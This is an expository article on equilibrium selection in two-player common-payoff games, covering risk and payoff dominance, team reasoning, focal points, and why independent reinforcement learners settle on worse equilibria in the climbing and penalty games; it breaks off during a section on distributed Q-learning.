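# Equilibrium selection in two-player cooperative games with asymmetric information

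## Games with one shared payoff, and what the players may not know

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Two robots carrying a table together are roughly in this position, as are two partners in a card game who win or lose as a team. The players' interests never conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate, because each must choose its own action and many such games have more than one joint plan that would work if both players followed it. Equilibrium selection is the question of which plan the players will reach, or ought to reach. The question becomes harder under asymmetric information, where one player knows something relevant that the other does not.

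Researchers in artificial intelligence also call common-payoff games "fully cooperative." "Cooperative" has another meaning in economics, where cooperative game theory studies coalitions whose members can make binding agreements. Players of a common-payoff game have the same interests, but they act separately and cannot rely on such agreements.

### One matrix for two players

Suppose player 1 picks an action a₁ from a finite set while player 2 picks an action a₂ from another. Most two-player games need two numbers for each pair of actions, one per player, but in a common-payoff game both players receive the same payoff, u(a₁, a₂), so a single matrix of these payoffs describes the game. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) define common-payoff games by this equality and remark that the players' only challenge is to coordinate.

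A Nash equilibrium is a joint plan in which no player can gain by changing only its own part. In a common-payoff matrix, a cell is an equilibrium when no other cell in its row or column has a higher payoff.

A joint action (b₁, b₂) with the highest payoff in the matrix is always an equilibrium. Neither player can gain by changing only its own action, because no other cell has a higher payoff.

The converse fails, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows with a game of two actions each, where K and P are any positive numbers:

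| | a₂ = 0 | a₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁ = 0** | 0 | −P |
| **a₁ = 1** | −P | K |

Both players prefer (1, 1), but (0, 0) is an equilibrium because a player who deviates from it alone lowers their shared payoff from 0 to −P. Since K can be arbitrarily large, an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome by any amount.

In some games, the players cannot get stuck in an inferior equilibrium. The economist Roy Radner proved in 1962 that in one class of team problems, with smooth and strictly convex costs, a plan that neither member can improve alone is unique and is also the best plan for the team. The costs in these problems have a single minimum, which is not guaranteed in a matrix with a handful of discrete actions. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) extends the study of when such optimal plans exist.

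### Two levers

Two players sit in separate rooms, each with two levers, A and B. They score 1 if they both pull the lever with the same label and 0 otherwise.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 pulls A and q the probability that player 2 does. The expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Player 1 does best with p = 1 when q is above one half and with p = 0 when q is below one half. When q is exactly one half, the expected payoff is 0.5 whatever p is, so player 1 cannot gain by changing p. The same reasoning holds for player 2. The game therefore has three equilibria: both pull A, both pull B, or each tosses a fair coin to decide. The expected payoff is 1 in the first two and 0.5 in the third.

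The coin-tossing equilibrium describes rather well what two strangers can expect if nothing distinguishes the two levers, although the slightest bias in one player's coin gives the other player a reason to prefer one lever. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, uses the same game, with two agents who move left or right, and observes that the agents can easily work out which joint actions are best. They still need a way to decide which of these to adopt.

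When two players must pull the same one of two levers, repeated play can establish a convention. In a learning rule that Boutilier discusses, each player counts the partner's past choices, picks the best response to those counts, and tosses a coin when the options look equally good. If the first two pulls match, both players repeat them forever. If they differ, each player expects the other to repeat its choice, so both switch and miss again. The counts are then level, and both toss again. Each round of tossing succeeds with probability one half, so the chance that the pair is still uncoordinated after k such rounds is 2⁻ᵏ. Chance determines which lever they settle on, and another pair may well settle on the other.

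Two famous coordination games, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, resemble common-payoff games but are not. In the stag hunt, with Garrido-Merchán's numbers, two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1 while the other gets 3, so a single matrix with one payoff per outcome cannot represent the game. Both hunters still agree on which outcome is best. In the battle of the sexes, a couple wants to see a film together, but one film gives the wife 2 and the husband 1, and the other reverses the numbers, so the choice between equilibria is partly a conflict. The stag hunt is still relevant here because researchers often test cooperative learning on it, and because its better (payoff-dominant) equilibrium differs from its safer (risk-dominant) one.

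### Agents that learn, and the Dec-POMDP

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves through trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought more total reward. Some methods keep a running estimate of each action's value and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Both produce a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action or to probabilities over actions. In the two-lever game, a policy is a single number, the p or q above.

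Most tasks last longer than one pull of a lever, and the agents see only part of what is going on. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, in which

- I is the set of agents;
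- S is the set of states the world can be in, with a known distribution over starting states;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, a₂), taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- R(s, a) is the reward, one number for the whole team;
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive;
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the new state it led to;
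- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Agent i remembers its own history hᵢ of actions and observations, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. For two agents, the joint policy is the product π₁(a₁ | h₁) π₂(a₂ | h₂). The agents act separately in the sense that neither factor contains the other agent's history. The two-lever game is the Dec-POMDP with one state, one step and no observations.

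The two-line proof also works with policies in place of actions, so a best joint policy is an equilibrium, though many equilibria are not best. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy* adds that games with a common payoff always have a best joint strategy that is deterministic. That strategy can be hard to find because the number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent can meet seven different histories over three steps, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. A fourth step raises the number of pairs above a billion. Amato notes that the computation needed for an exact solution is essentially doubly exponential in the worst case.

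This computational burden is separate from equilibrium selection. Anyone can solve the two-lever game in their head, but even unlimited computing power would not help them predict which lever a stranger will pull.

### Why one controller has no such problem

The selection problem disappears if a single controller chooses both actions, because it can treat each pair (a₁, a₂) as one action and pick the pair with the largest payoff in the matrix. If several pairs tie, the controller can pick any of them, since it carries out both actions. Amato explains that when everyone can see the full state, ordinary single-agent methods can solve a longer game in this way, and each agent then receives its part of the solution.

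Garrido-Merchán cautions that this reduction gives the right value for the best plan but no rule by which separate agents would arrive at the same plan. If player 1 takes its half of (A, A) and player 2 takes its half of (B, B), each follows its part of an optimal plan, but the pair scores 0.

The controller need not be present during play if one designer fixes both policies beforehand, as when a single program trains two agents together and then has them act separately. The designer can decide which lever to pull, but cannot let agent 1 act on something that only agent 2 will see. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) identifies team members' inability to share their information as the basic difference between team problems and centralised ones.

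### Three difficulties

So there are three separate ways for a well-meaning pair to do badly.

Learners may reach one equilibrium when another would pay more. In a game given by Garrido-Merchán, each player has three actions and the best joint action pays 10. If each learner settles on whatever looks best against a partner who is still acting at random, the pair gets 4. A proof that a learning method converges does not rule this out. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) note in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that methods which adjust action probabilities step by step converge near stable equilibria, but that this does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

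Learners may also be unable to pick the same equilibrium when several are equally good. Suppose a pair of agents scores 1 if their symbols match and 0 otherwise. One training run produces two agents that always send the symbol 0, and another produces two that always send 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but a pair with one agent from each run scores 0. Neither run contains a mistake that better training could correct, and the failure shows up only when someone compares self-play (partners from the same run) with cross-play (partners from different runs).

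Finally, the players may have different information. Even the best pair of policies can then earn a lower payoff than a planner who sees everything, and more training on the same observations will not remove the difference.

A remedy for one of these difficulties may not solve another. More patient exploration might raise the pair's payoff in Garrido-Merchán's game from 4 to 10, but it would not help two strangers coordinate on a lever. The difficulties can also occur together, and private information often introduces the other two.

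### Three kinds of private information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) lists four things a player may be uncertain about: the structure of the game, the moves made so far, what the other players will do, and what they are thinking. For a team of two, it helps to sort private information by whether it concerns the state, the rules or the partner's policy. A player can have beliefs about the partner's beliefs in any of these three cases.

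The players may not know the state of the world. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and two rescuers each get an independent private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Each rescuer must enter a door. They score 10 if both enter the right one, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and some negative number p if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. If each rescuer follows their own signal, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32, for an average of 6 + 0.32p. With p = −2 this is 5.36, close to the planner's score. With p = −20 it is −0.4, and the rescuers would do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. For the same signal accuracy, whether they should follow their signals depends on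 the penalty for splitting up, and the break-even point is p = −18.75.

The case p = −20 also contains the other two difficulties. "Always left" and "always right" are equally good plans, so the rescuers face the same problem as with the two levers. Following the signals is worse than either plan but is still an equilibrium, because when one rescuer follows their signal, the other only makes a split more likely by doing anything else.

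A player may not know **the rules** of the game, meaning the payoff function, the available actions and their effects, as opposed to the current state of play. In a variant of the lever game, only one lever pays when both players pull it. A and B are equally likely to be that lever, and only player 1 is told which it is. If the players pull at the same time, player 2 can only guess, and the pair can expect 0.5 at best. If player 2 can watch player 1 first, the pair can score 1 every time, because player 1 can pull the lever that pays and player 2 can copy. But it is also an equilibrium for both to always pull A. Player 1 gains nothing by pulling B if player 2 will pull A anyway, and player 2 learns nothing by watching a partner who always pulls A. Assistance games, in which one player knows the payoffs and the other must infer them, extend this situation.

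A modeller can treat ignorance of the rules as ignorance of the state. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about a game's structure can be reduced to uncertainty about its payoffs, which the modeller can then treat as a hidden part of the state that never changes. This reduction is useful, but its usual form assumes that both players agree on which games are possible and how likely each one is. Players with different views of the rules may not agree on this.

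**The partner's policy.** Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers, and the pair scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both players know the rules completely and there is no hidden state, so the only thing each player doesn't know is the other's policy. With no prior agreement, they can do no better than pick at random, for an expected score of 0.1. If one player knew the other's policy and that policy stayed fixed, the player could treat the partner as part of the environment and solve an ordinary single-agent problem. Here neither policy is given in advance, so each player's best choice depends on a choice the other is still trying to make.

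## What it means to select an equilibrium when interests coincide

Two strangers who must choose the same lever from an identical pair can only guess. If one lever had a higher payoff, guessing would seem absurd, since both players would want that lever and each would know that the other did. But it is surprisingly hard to turn this into an argument for choosing it. Game theorists can rank equilibria and work out which ones players drift towards over time, but neither method gives an individual player a reason to pull the better lever.

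### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium. Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by deviating alone. In a two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. If the players' positions are symmetric, its action is also the better reply to a partner who chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin.

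The two criteria conflict in the stag hunt, where the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt drops from 4 to 3, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. If both are hunting hares, a hunter who goes after the stag alone drops from 3 to 1, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

No such conflict can arise in a common-payoff game with two actions each and two strict equilibria (equilibria in which a lone deviator always loses something). Put the equilibria on the diagonal, with a > b:

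| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | a | c |
| **Down** | d | b |

If player 1 deviates from (Up, Left), the payoff is d, and if player 2 deviates, it is c, so the product of the losses is (a − c)(a − d). From (Down, Right), player 1's deviation gives c and player 2's gives d, so the product is (b − c)(b − d). Both factors of the second product are positive because the equilibrium is strict. Since a > b, each factor of the first product is larger than the matching factor of the second, so the first product is larger and the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant.

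The proof works because it compares both equilibria with the same two numbers, c and d. In the stag hunt, a mismatch gives the two hunters different payoffs, so a hunter who leaves the stag falls to 3, while one who leaves the hare falls to 1. The hare is safer only because of this difference, so the conflict arises only when the players' payoffs differ.

Even so, a risk-dominant equilibrium may look risky to one of the players. Let a = 3, b = 2, c = −10 and d = 0. The product is 39 for (Up, Left) and 24 for (Down, Right), so (Up, Left) is risk-dominant. But against a partner who tosses a coin, Up averages −3.5 and Down averages 1, so a cautious player 1 chooses Down. By the same test, a cautious player 2 chooses Left, and the pair scores 0.

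This cannot happen if c = d. The better equilibrium then also gives each player the best worst case. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) call this combination super-dominance in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. They study populations of agents who usually choose the best reply but sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, a population spends a positive share of its time at a super-dominant equilibrium, however rare the mistakes become and whether the agents seek risk or avoid it.

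### Noisy replies and the long run

In an example of Garrido-Merchán's, the players' initial beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach. The two equilibria of a common-payoff game have payoffs of 3 and 1, a mismatch gives 0, and the players follow the same counting rule as the pair with the two levers. The better action is the best reply whenever a player thinks the partner will choose it with probability above 1/4. A pair that starts from a belief of 0.49 therefore goes straight to the better equilibrium, while a pair that starts from 0.2 goes to the worse one and stays there.

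Occasional mistakes can remove this dependence on the starting point. In log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, one player is chosen at random each round to reconsider its action while the other repeats its last one. The chosen player picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is what that action would earn against the other player's repeated action. The choice is uniformly random when β = 0 and approaches the best reply as β grows.

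Log-linear learning has simple long-run behaviour in potential games, which are games with a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one player alone changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. A common-payoff game is a potential game whose Φ is the shared payoff. The stag hunt is also a potential game, with Φ = −1 when both players hunt the stag, −2 when they choose differently and 0 when both hunt hares. Under log-linear learning, the share of time that the players spend at a joint action is, in the long run, proportional to exp(βΦ). As β grows, they spend nearly all of their time where Φ is highest.

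The table compares Garrido-Merchán's figures for the stag hunt with the same calculation for the common-payoff game above.

| β | Stag (pays 4) | Hare (pays 3) | Common payoff 3 | Common payoff 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.427 | 0.551 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.853 | 0.977 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Garrido-Merchán's lesson for people who train cooperative agents is that independent learners who keep exploring end up at the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes rather than the best one. This is true of the stag hunt but not of common-payoff games under the same rule, because in those games the best outcome is the one that maximizes Φ.

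However, the result requires strong assumptions. Each player must know what payoffs its other actions would have given, which an agent that learns only from its own rewards does not. The game must also have an exact potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, proved that the rule can fail to select the maximiser of Φ in wider classes of games.

Whether the players take turns also affects how often they match. Suppose that both players at the two identical levers reconsider at the same time, and that each copies the other's last pull with probability s. If both copy, a mismatched pair swaps levers. The pair reaches a match only if exactly one player copies, which has probability 2s(1 − s), and a matched pair splits up with the same probability. In the long run they match half the time, as they would by tossing coins. Players who take turns match nearly all the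 time when β is large, but they spend half of that time on each lever, so the rule does not select between equally good equilibria.

A large β makes the players favour the best outcome more strongly, but it also lengthens the wait to reach it, because the mistakes that get them there become rarer. When the pair is at the worse equilibrium in the earlier game with payoffs of 3 and 1, one player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^β) in each round. If the partner moves next, the partner will almost certainly follow, but if the same player moves again, that player will almost certainly switch back. About half of the attempts succeed, so the pair needs roughly 2e^β rounds, which is 300 for β = 5 and 44,000 for β = 10. If a mismatch has a payoff of −P and the worse equilibrium has a payoff of 0, the wait grows with e^(βP), and a higher payoff at the better equilibrium hardly shortens it.

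Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, proved that this is typical of the worst cases. The time that a potential game takes to approach its long-run behaviour grows at most roughly as exp(βΔΦ), where ΔΦ is the gap between the highest and lowest values of Φ, and some games do take that long. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, gave the first bound for potential games in general on the number of rounds needed to come within a chosen distance of the best outcome. They also showed that similar guarantees hold when a player compares only two actions per round, or when its payoffs are slightly noisy. However, the bound can be too large to be useful in practice. For two players with four actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, where the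 best joint action beats every other by 0.5, their formula gives an upper bound of about 10²⁶ rounds to come within 0.1 of the best expected payoff. Actual pairs may be far quicker.

### The Hi-Lo puzzle

Players who meet only once cannot rely on repeated play to select an equilibrium. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. High is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone chooses it in experiments. This is a puzzle because standard game theory does not prescribe that choice.

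1. Each player chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the partner.
2. Both players know the payoffs and know that both are rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.
3. If the partner chooses High with probability q, High is worth 2q and Low is worth 1 − q. High is therefore better only if q is above 1/3.
4. So a player needs grounds for thinking that q is above 1/3. Since the partner is rational, this means grounds for thinking that the partner has a reason to choose High.
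5. But the partner is in the same position, and has a reason to choose High only if it has grounds for expecting the first player to do so.

The reasoning is circular. It shows only that the first two premises do not rule out Low, since two players who each expect Low are rational to choose it, and their beliefs are correct. It would not help if the players cared more about each other. Gold and Colman point out that if each player maximises a weighted average of both payoffs, the matrix stays the same, because the two payoffs were already equal.

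Harsanyi and Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. This assumes what it was supposed to explain, and they themselves regarded it as a stopgap. Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument about a version of the stag hunt. In that game, each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag regardless of their own plan, so neither learns anything from the other's promise to hunt it. The argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who intends to choose Low wants the partner to choose Low as well, and so has no motive to promise High. Aumann's argument is therefore no reason to drop the axiom for common-payoff games, although the axiom still doesn't explain why rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

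Level-k theories start from a level-0 player, who picks at random without reasoning. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Against a random partner, High is worth 1 and Low is worth ½, so everyone from level 1 upwards chooses High. Gold and Colman object that this explains the choice by giving players beliefs that are often false, since a level-1 player assumes that their partner picks at random when the partner may be reasoning just as hard. The method can also fail with more actions, as it did in the three-action game where the pair got 4 instead of 10. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested people on games designed to separate this explanation from its main rival and found that their choices did not fit best replies to a random partner.

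That rival is team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" It looks for the best joint action and, if there is exactly one, does its own part. Each player separately makes the calculation that a single controller would make. In Bacharach's version, each player team-reasons with some probability ω, and team reasoners take into account that their partner may not. Even if players who don't team-reason were sure to choose Low in Hi-Lo, the best plan for team reasoners would still be High as long as ω was above 2/3.

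Team reasoning does not explain why a player should think as a member of the team. Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology. Sugden treats it as a choice that rationality does not require, and in his later work even (Low, Low) can count as a solution if it leaves both players better off than what each could secure alone. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that it is rational to identify with a group, and think a moral justification is more promising. They therefore argue only that High is rational for players who already think of themselves as a team and know this about each other.

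The experiments do not settle which account describes people best. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one that strongly supported team reasoning and one that supported the level-k approach.

### Labels, focal points and conventions

Team reasoning cannot decide between two equally good levers, because there is no single best joint action. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study what players can achieve by reason alone in games where they win or lose together. They require a player's method to ignore the names of the actions, so that it treats two actions alike whenever swapping names turns one into the other. Such a method can avoid an action that always loses, or pick one that always wins. With two identical levers it must allow both, so it cannot guarantee a match.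 If the players could use names, they could win every winnable game by agreeing beforehand to play the alphabetically first winning combination. But names help only if both players expect to use them in the same way.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate without any agreement by looking for a focal point, an option that each expects the other to notice and to expect them to notice. If one of ten levers is red, most people will presumably pull it, although its colour has no effect on the payoff. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden investigated the effect experimentally in *Focal points in pure coordination games* (1994), and conspicuous labels greatly raise the rate of matching in such games. A label can help even if it doesn't sway everyone. If 60% of people pull the red lever and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine, two strangers match with probability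 0.6² + 9 × (0.4/9)² ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.1 if everyone picks at random.

People use labels to coordinate much less when the matching outcomes pay the two players slightly different amounts, so that their interests no longer fully coincide. In some experiments, payoff differences of around two per cent pushed coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

The philosopher David Lewis described a salient option as one that "stands out from the rest by its uniqueness in some conspicuous respect". Salience plausibly explains why people succeed in coordinating, but it does not remove the circularity in Hi-Lo. A player has a reason to choose an option because it stands out only if the partner will choose it for the same reason, and the partner has the same problem.

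In *Convention* (1969), Lewis explains how the missing expectation can come from past behaviour. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring coordination problem is a convention if, roughly, everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have followed if the others had, and all this must be common knowledge among them. Driving on the left is the usual example. Drivers expect others to keep left because they have done so before, and this expectation gives each driver a reason to keep left too. The pair that settled on a lever after a few coin tosses had the beginnings of a convention. A convention need not be the best one available. If a population has always chosen Low, each member has a good reason to choose Low again.

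### Watching the partner prepare

Strangers have no shared history, but they may be able to observe each other's preparations. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) splits an action into preparation and execution. Each player prepares an action, then gets a signal about the other's preparation that is correct with probability above one half. Each then decides whether to go ahead. If both agree, they carry out their plans. Otherwise both start again, and the delay slightly reduces the value of the eventual payoff.

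Suppose players occasionally prepare the better action by mistake. A player can then prepare the better action every time and refuse to go ahead until the signal indicates that the partner has done the same. If signals are precise and delay reduces payoffs only slightly, this strategy yields a higher payoff than settling for the worse equilibrium, so players abandon that equilibrium. Kuhle proves that, as the signals approach certainty and the payoff lost to delay approaches zero, the probability that play ends in the payoff-dominant outcome approaches one in every equilibrium. This holds even in a stag hunt where hunting hare is risk-dominant.

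The conditions are easier to meet when both players receive the same payoff, but they are still demanding. In one example, a match gives a payoff of 2 or 1, a mismatch gives a small positive payoff, and mistakes occur in 5% of rounds. If signals are 99% accurate and each delay reduces the payoff by 1%, Kuhle's formula guarantees the better outcome with a probability of only 43%. This rises to 92% if signals are 99.9% accurate and each delay reduces the payoff by 0.1%. Without mistakes, it remains an equilibrium for both players to prepare the worse action, since neither ever sees a reason to try anything else.

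Equilibrium selection also depends on the power to refuse. In the stag hunt, if either player can force both plans through without penalty, all the original equilibria return, because a hare hunter is willing to leave the other player to hunt the stag alone. With a shared payoff, a player who forces mismatched plans through lowers their own payoff, so forcing cannot sustain the worse equilibrium when mistakes are rare and delays do little harm.

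Watching each other can help players coordinate even when neither option is better. Two strangers choosing between two identical levers could each prepare to pull one at random, look at the other's choice, and start again until they match. With perfect signals, this takes two attempts on average.

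## Why agents that learn together settle on a worse equilibrium

Players who know the payoffs can see which equilibrium is best, but learning agents usually start without knowing them. They estimate how good each action is from the rewards they receive when they try it, and those rewards depend on what the partner was doing at the time. Early in training the partner is mostly experimenting, so each agent first learns which actions do well with a partner who acts more or less at random. In many games, those actions are not part of the best equilibrium.

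### Learning with and without sight of the partner

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of learner. An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward. It keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action a, and whenever it chooses a and receives a reward r, it applies a simple form of the Q-learning rule:

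Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the newest reward. If α is small, Q(a) is roughly an average of the recent rewards from action a.

A joint-action learner also sees what its partner did. Player 1 applies the same rule to an estimate Q(a₁, a₂) for every pair of actions, and so gradually learns the whole matrix. It also counts the partner's past actions and uses their frequencies P(a₂) to value its own:

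EV(a₁) = Σ P(a₂) Q(a₁, a₂), summed over the partner's actions a₂

Both kinds of learner have to keep trying actions that look inferior. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent picks actions using the log-linear learning formula, replacing the exact payoff with Q(a) or EV(a) and β with 1/T. Designers usually lower the temperature T during training, so the agent chooses almost at random at first and later nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value.

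In a two-lever game with a payoff of 10 for matching, Claus and Boutilier found that the joint-action learner coordinated only slightly faster than the independent learner. Its extra knowledge hardly affects its choices, because it calculates each action's expected value (EV) by averaging the payoff matrix over the partner's behaviour, which gives nearly the same number as the independent learner's running average.

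### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's best-known example is the climbing game, in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. The last column and the last row give each action's average payoff against a partner who picks all three actions equally often:

| | A | B | C | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
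| **Player 2's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The equilibria are (A, A), which pays 11, and (B, B), which pays 7.

The action that leads to the payoff of 11 looks worst to player 1, and only B looks worse to player 2. Both players strongly prefer C, so they almost always start at (C, C), which yields 5 and is not an equilibrium.

Player 1 then discovers that B yields 6 against a partner who keeps choosing C, and switches to B. Player 2 in turn discovers that B yields 7 against B, and switches too. Both stay with B, because a player who tries A alone drops from 7 to −30.

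An agent benefits from each step only once its partner has almost stopped exploring. Suppose player 2 chooses C except in a fraction ε of rounds, which it divides evenly between A and B. For player 1, the expected payoff is then 5(1 − ε) from C and 6(1 − ε) − 11.5ε from B, so B is better only if ε is below 8%. Once player 1 has switched to B, the same calculation shows that player 2 benefits from following only if player 1 explores in fewer than 5.4% of rounds. A would be better for player 1 than C only if player 2 chose A in more than 61% of rounds and divided the rest evenly between B and C, but agents that explore little enough to climb hardly ever choose A.

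Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one, provided that learning rates decrease at a suitable rate, every agent keeps trying every action, and exploration gradually declines to zero. The proof does not establish which equilibrium they reach. Convergence can also be slow, because declining exploration makes each successive step slower, and a joint-action learner must see enough of its partner's new behaviour to outweigh a long record of the old.

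### A penalty for mismatching

In the penalty game, the best equilibria are tied, and k is zero or negative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30, while B still averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier found that pairs reached a payoff of 10 less often as the penalty grew, and they considered (B, B) virtually certain at k = −100.

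Independent learners can still reach the better equilibrium if their settings are carefully tuned. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) reports that independent Q-learners reached a payoff of 10 in 97% of trials with a penalty of k = −100. Their learning rate was 0.9, so each estimate depended mostly on the last reward, and one lucky match could outweigh many earlier penalties. Success also depended on how quickly the temperature, which controls exploration, fell from its starting value of 5,000. Multiplying it by 0.9 after every round gave no successes, while factors of 0.99, 0.997 and 0.998 gave 62%, 97% and 73%. A designer who doesn't already know the best payoff has no obvious way to tell which of these schedules is right.

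Joint-action learners can also escape a worse equilibrium by changing how they value actions. A pair stuck at (B, B) may have learned the whole matrix, including both 10s, and still choose B because each expects the other to. Claus and Boutilier therefore tried valuing each action by the highest payoff it could bring, MaxQ(a₁) = max Q(a₁, a₂) over the partner's actions. This did badly in the penalty game because A and C tie at 10 and the agents have no way to coordinate on one of them. Two modified versions reached a payoff of 10 every time in preliminary experiments. One multiplied MaxQ by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, and the other averaged MaxQ with EV.

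### Relative overgeneralisation and the five obstacles

The preference for C in the climbing game is an instance of relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent prefers an action that does fairly well against many partner actions to one that is best with the right partner action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example without penalties. The rows of the payoff matrix are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7), so the actions' average payoffs are 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33. The agents drift towards the payoff of 7, although they would reach 10 if they compared the highest payoff in each row.

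Wei and Luke state that the problem needs at least three actions per player. With two actions each, one player can favour the worse equilibrium, but not both. Suppose the matches have payoffs a and b, with a > b, and the mismatches have payoffs c and d. Both players would favour the worse equilibrium only if a + c < b + d and a + d < b + c. Adding these inequalities gives a < b, which contradicts a > b.

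Relative overgeneralisation overlaps with the five obstacles that Matignon and colleagues identify for independent learners. Three of these concern how to interpret a surprising reward. Suppose an action that has been paying 7 suddenly brings −30. The partner may have changed its policy for good, in which case the agent should adapt (**non-stationarity**). The partner may only be exploring, in which case the agent should ignore the result (**alter-exploration**). Or the game's rewards may be random, in which case the agent should average them (**stochasticity**). An independent learner sees the same −30 in all three cases. Exploration across the group is also more common than each agent's own rate suggests. If n agents each explore independently with probability ε, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 9.75% for two agents at 5%.

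The remaining obstacles come from the payoffs. **Pareto-selection** arises when there are several best equilibria and the players get a lower payoff if each plays its part of a different one, as when one plays A and the other plays C in the penalty game. A **shadowed equilibrium** is one where the worst payoff after a single player deviates is lower than the worst payoff after a single player deviates from some other joint action. In the climbing game, a single player's deviation from (A, A) or (B, B) can bring −30, while one from (C, C) never brings less than 0, so (C, C) shadows both equilibria. Shadowing depends on worst-case payoffs and relative overgeneralisation on average payoffs, so one can occur without the other. In Wei and Luke's example, no joint action shadows the one with a payoff of 10, but both agents still get higher average payoffs from other actions.

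### Forgiving the partner's mistakes

If low rewards early in training are mostly the partner's fault, an agent could simply disregard them. In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an estimate never goes down:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

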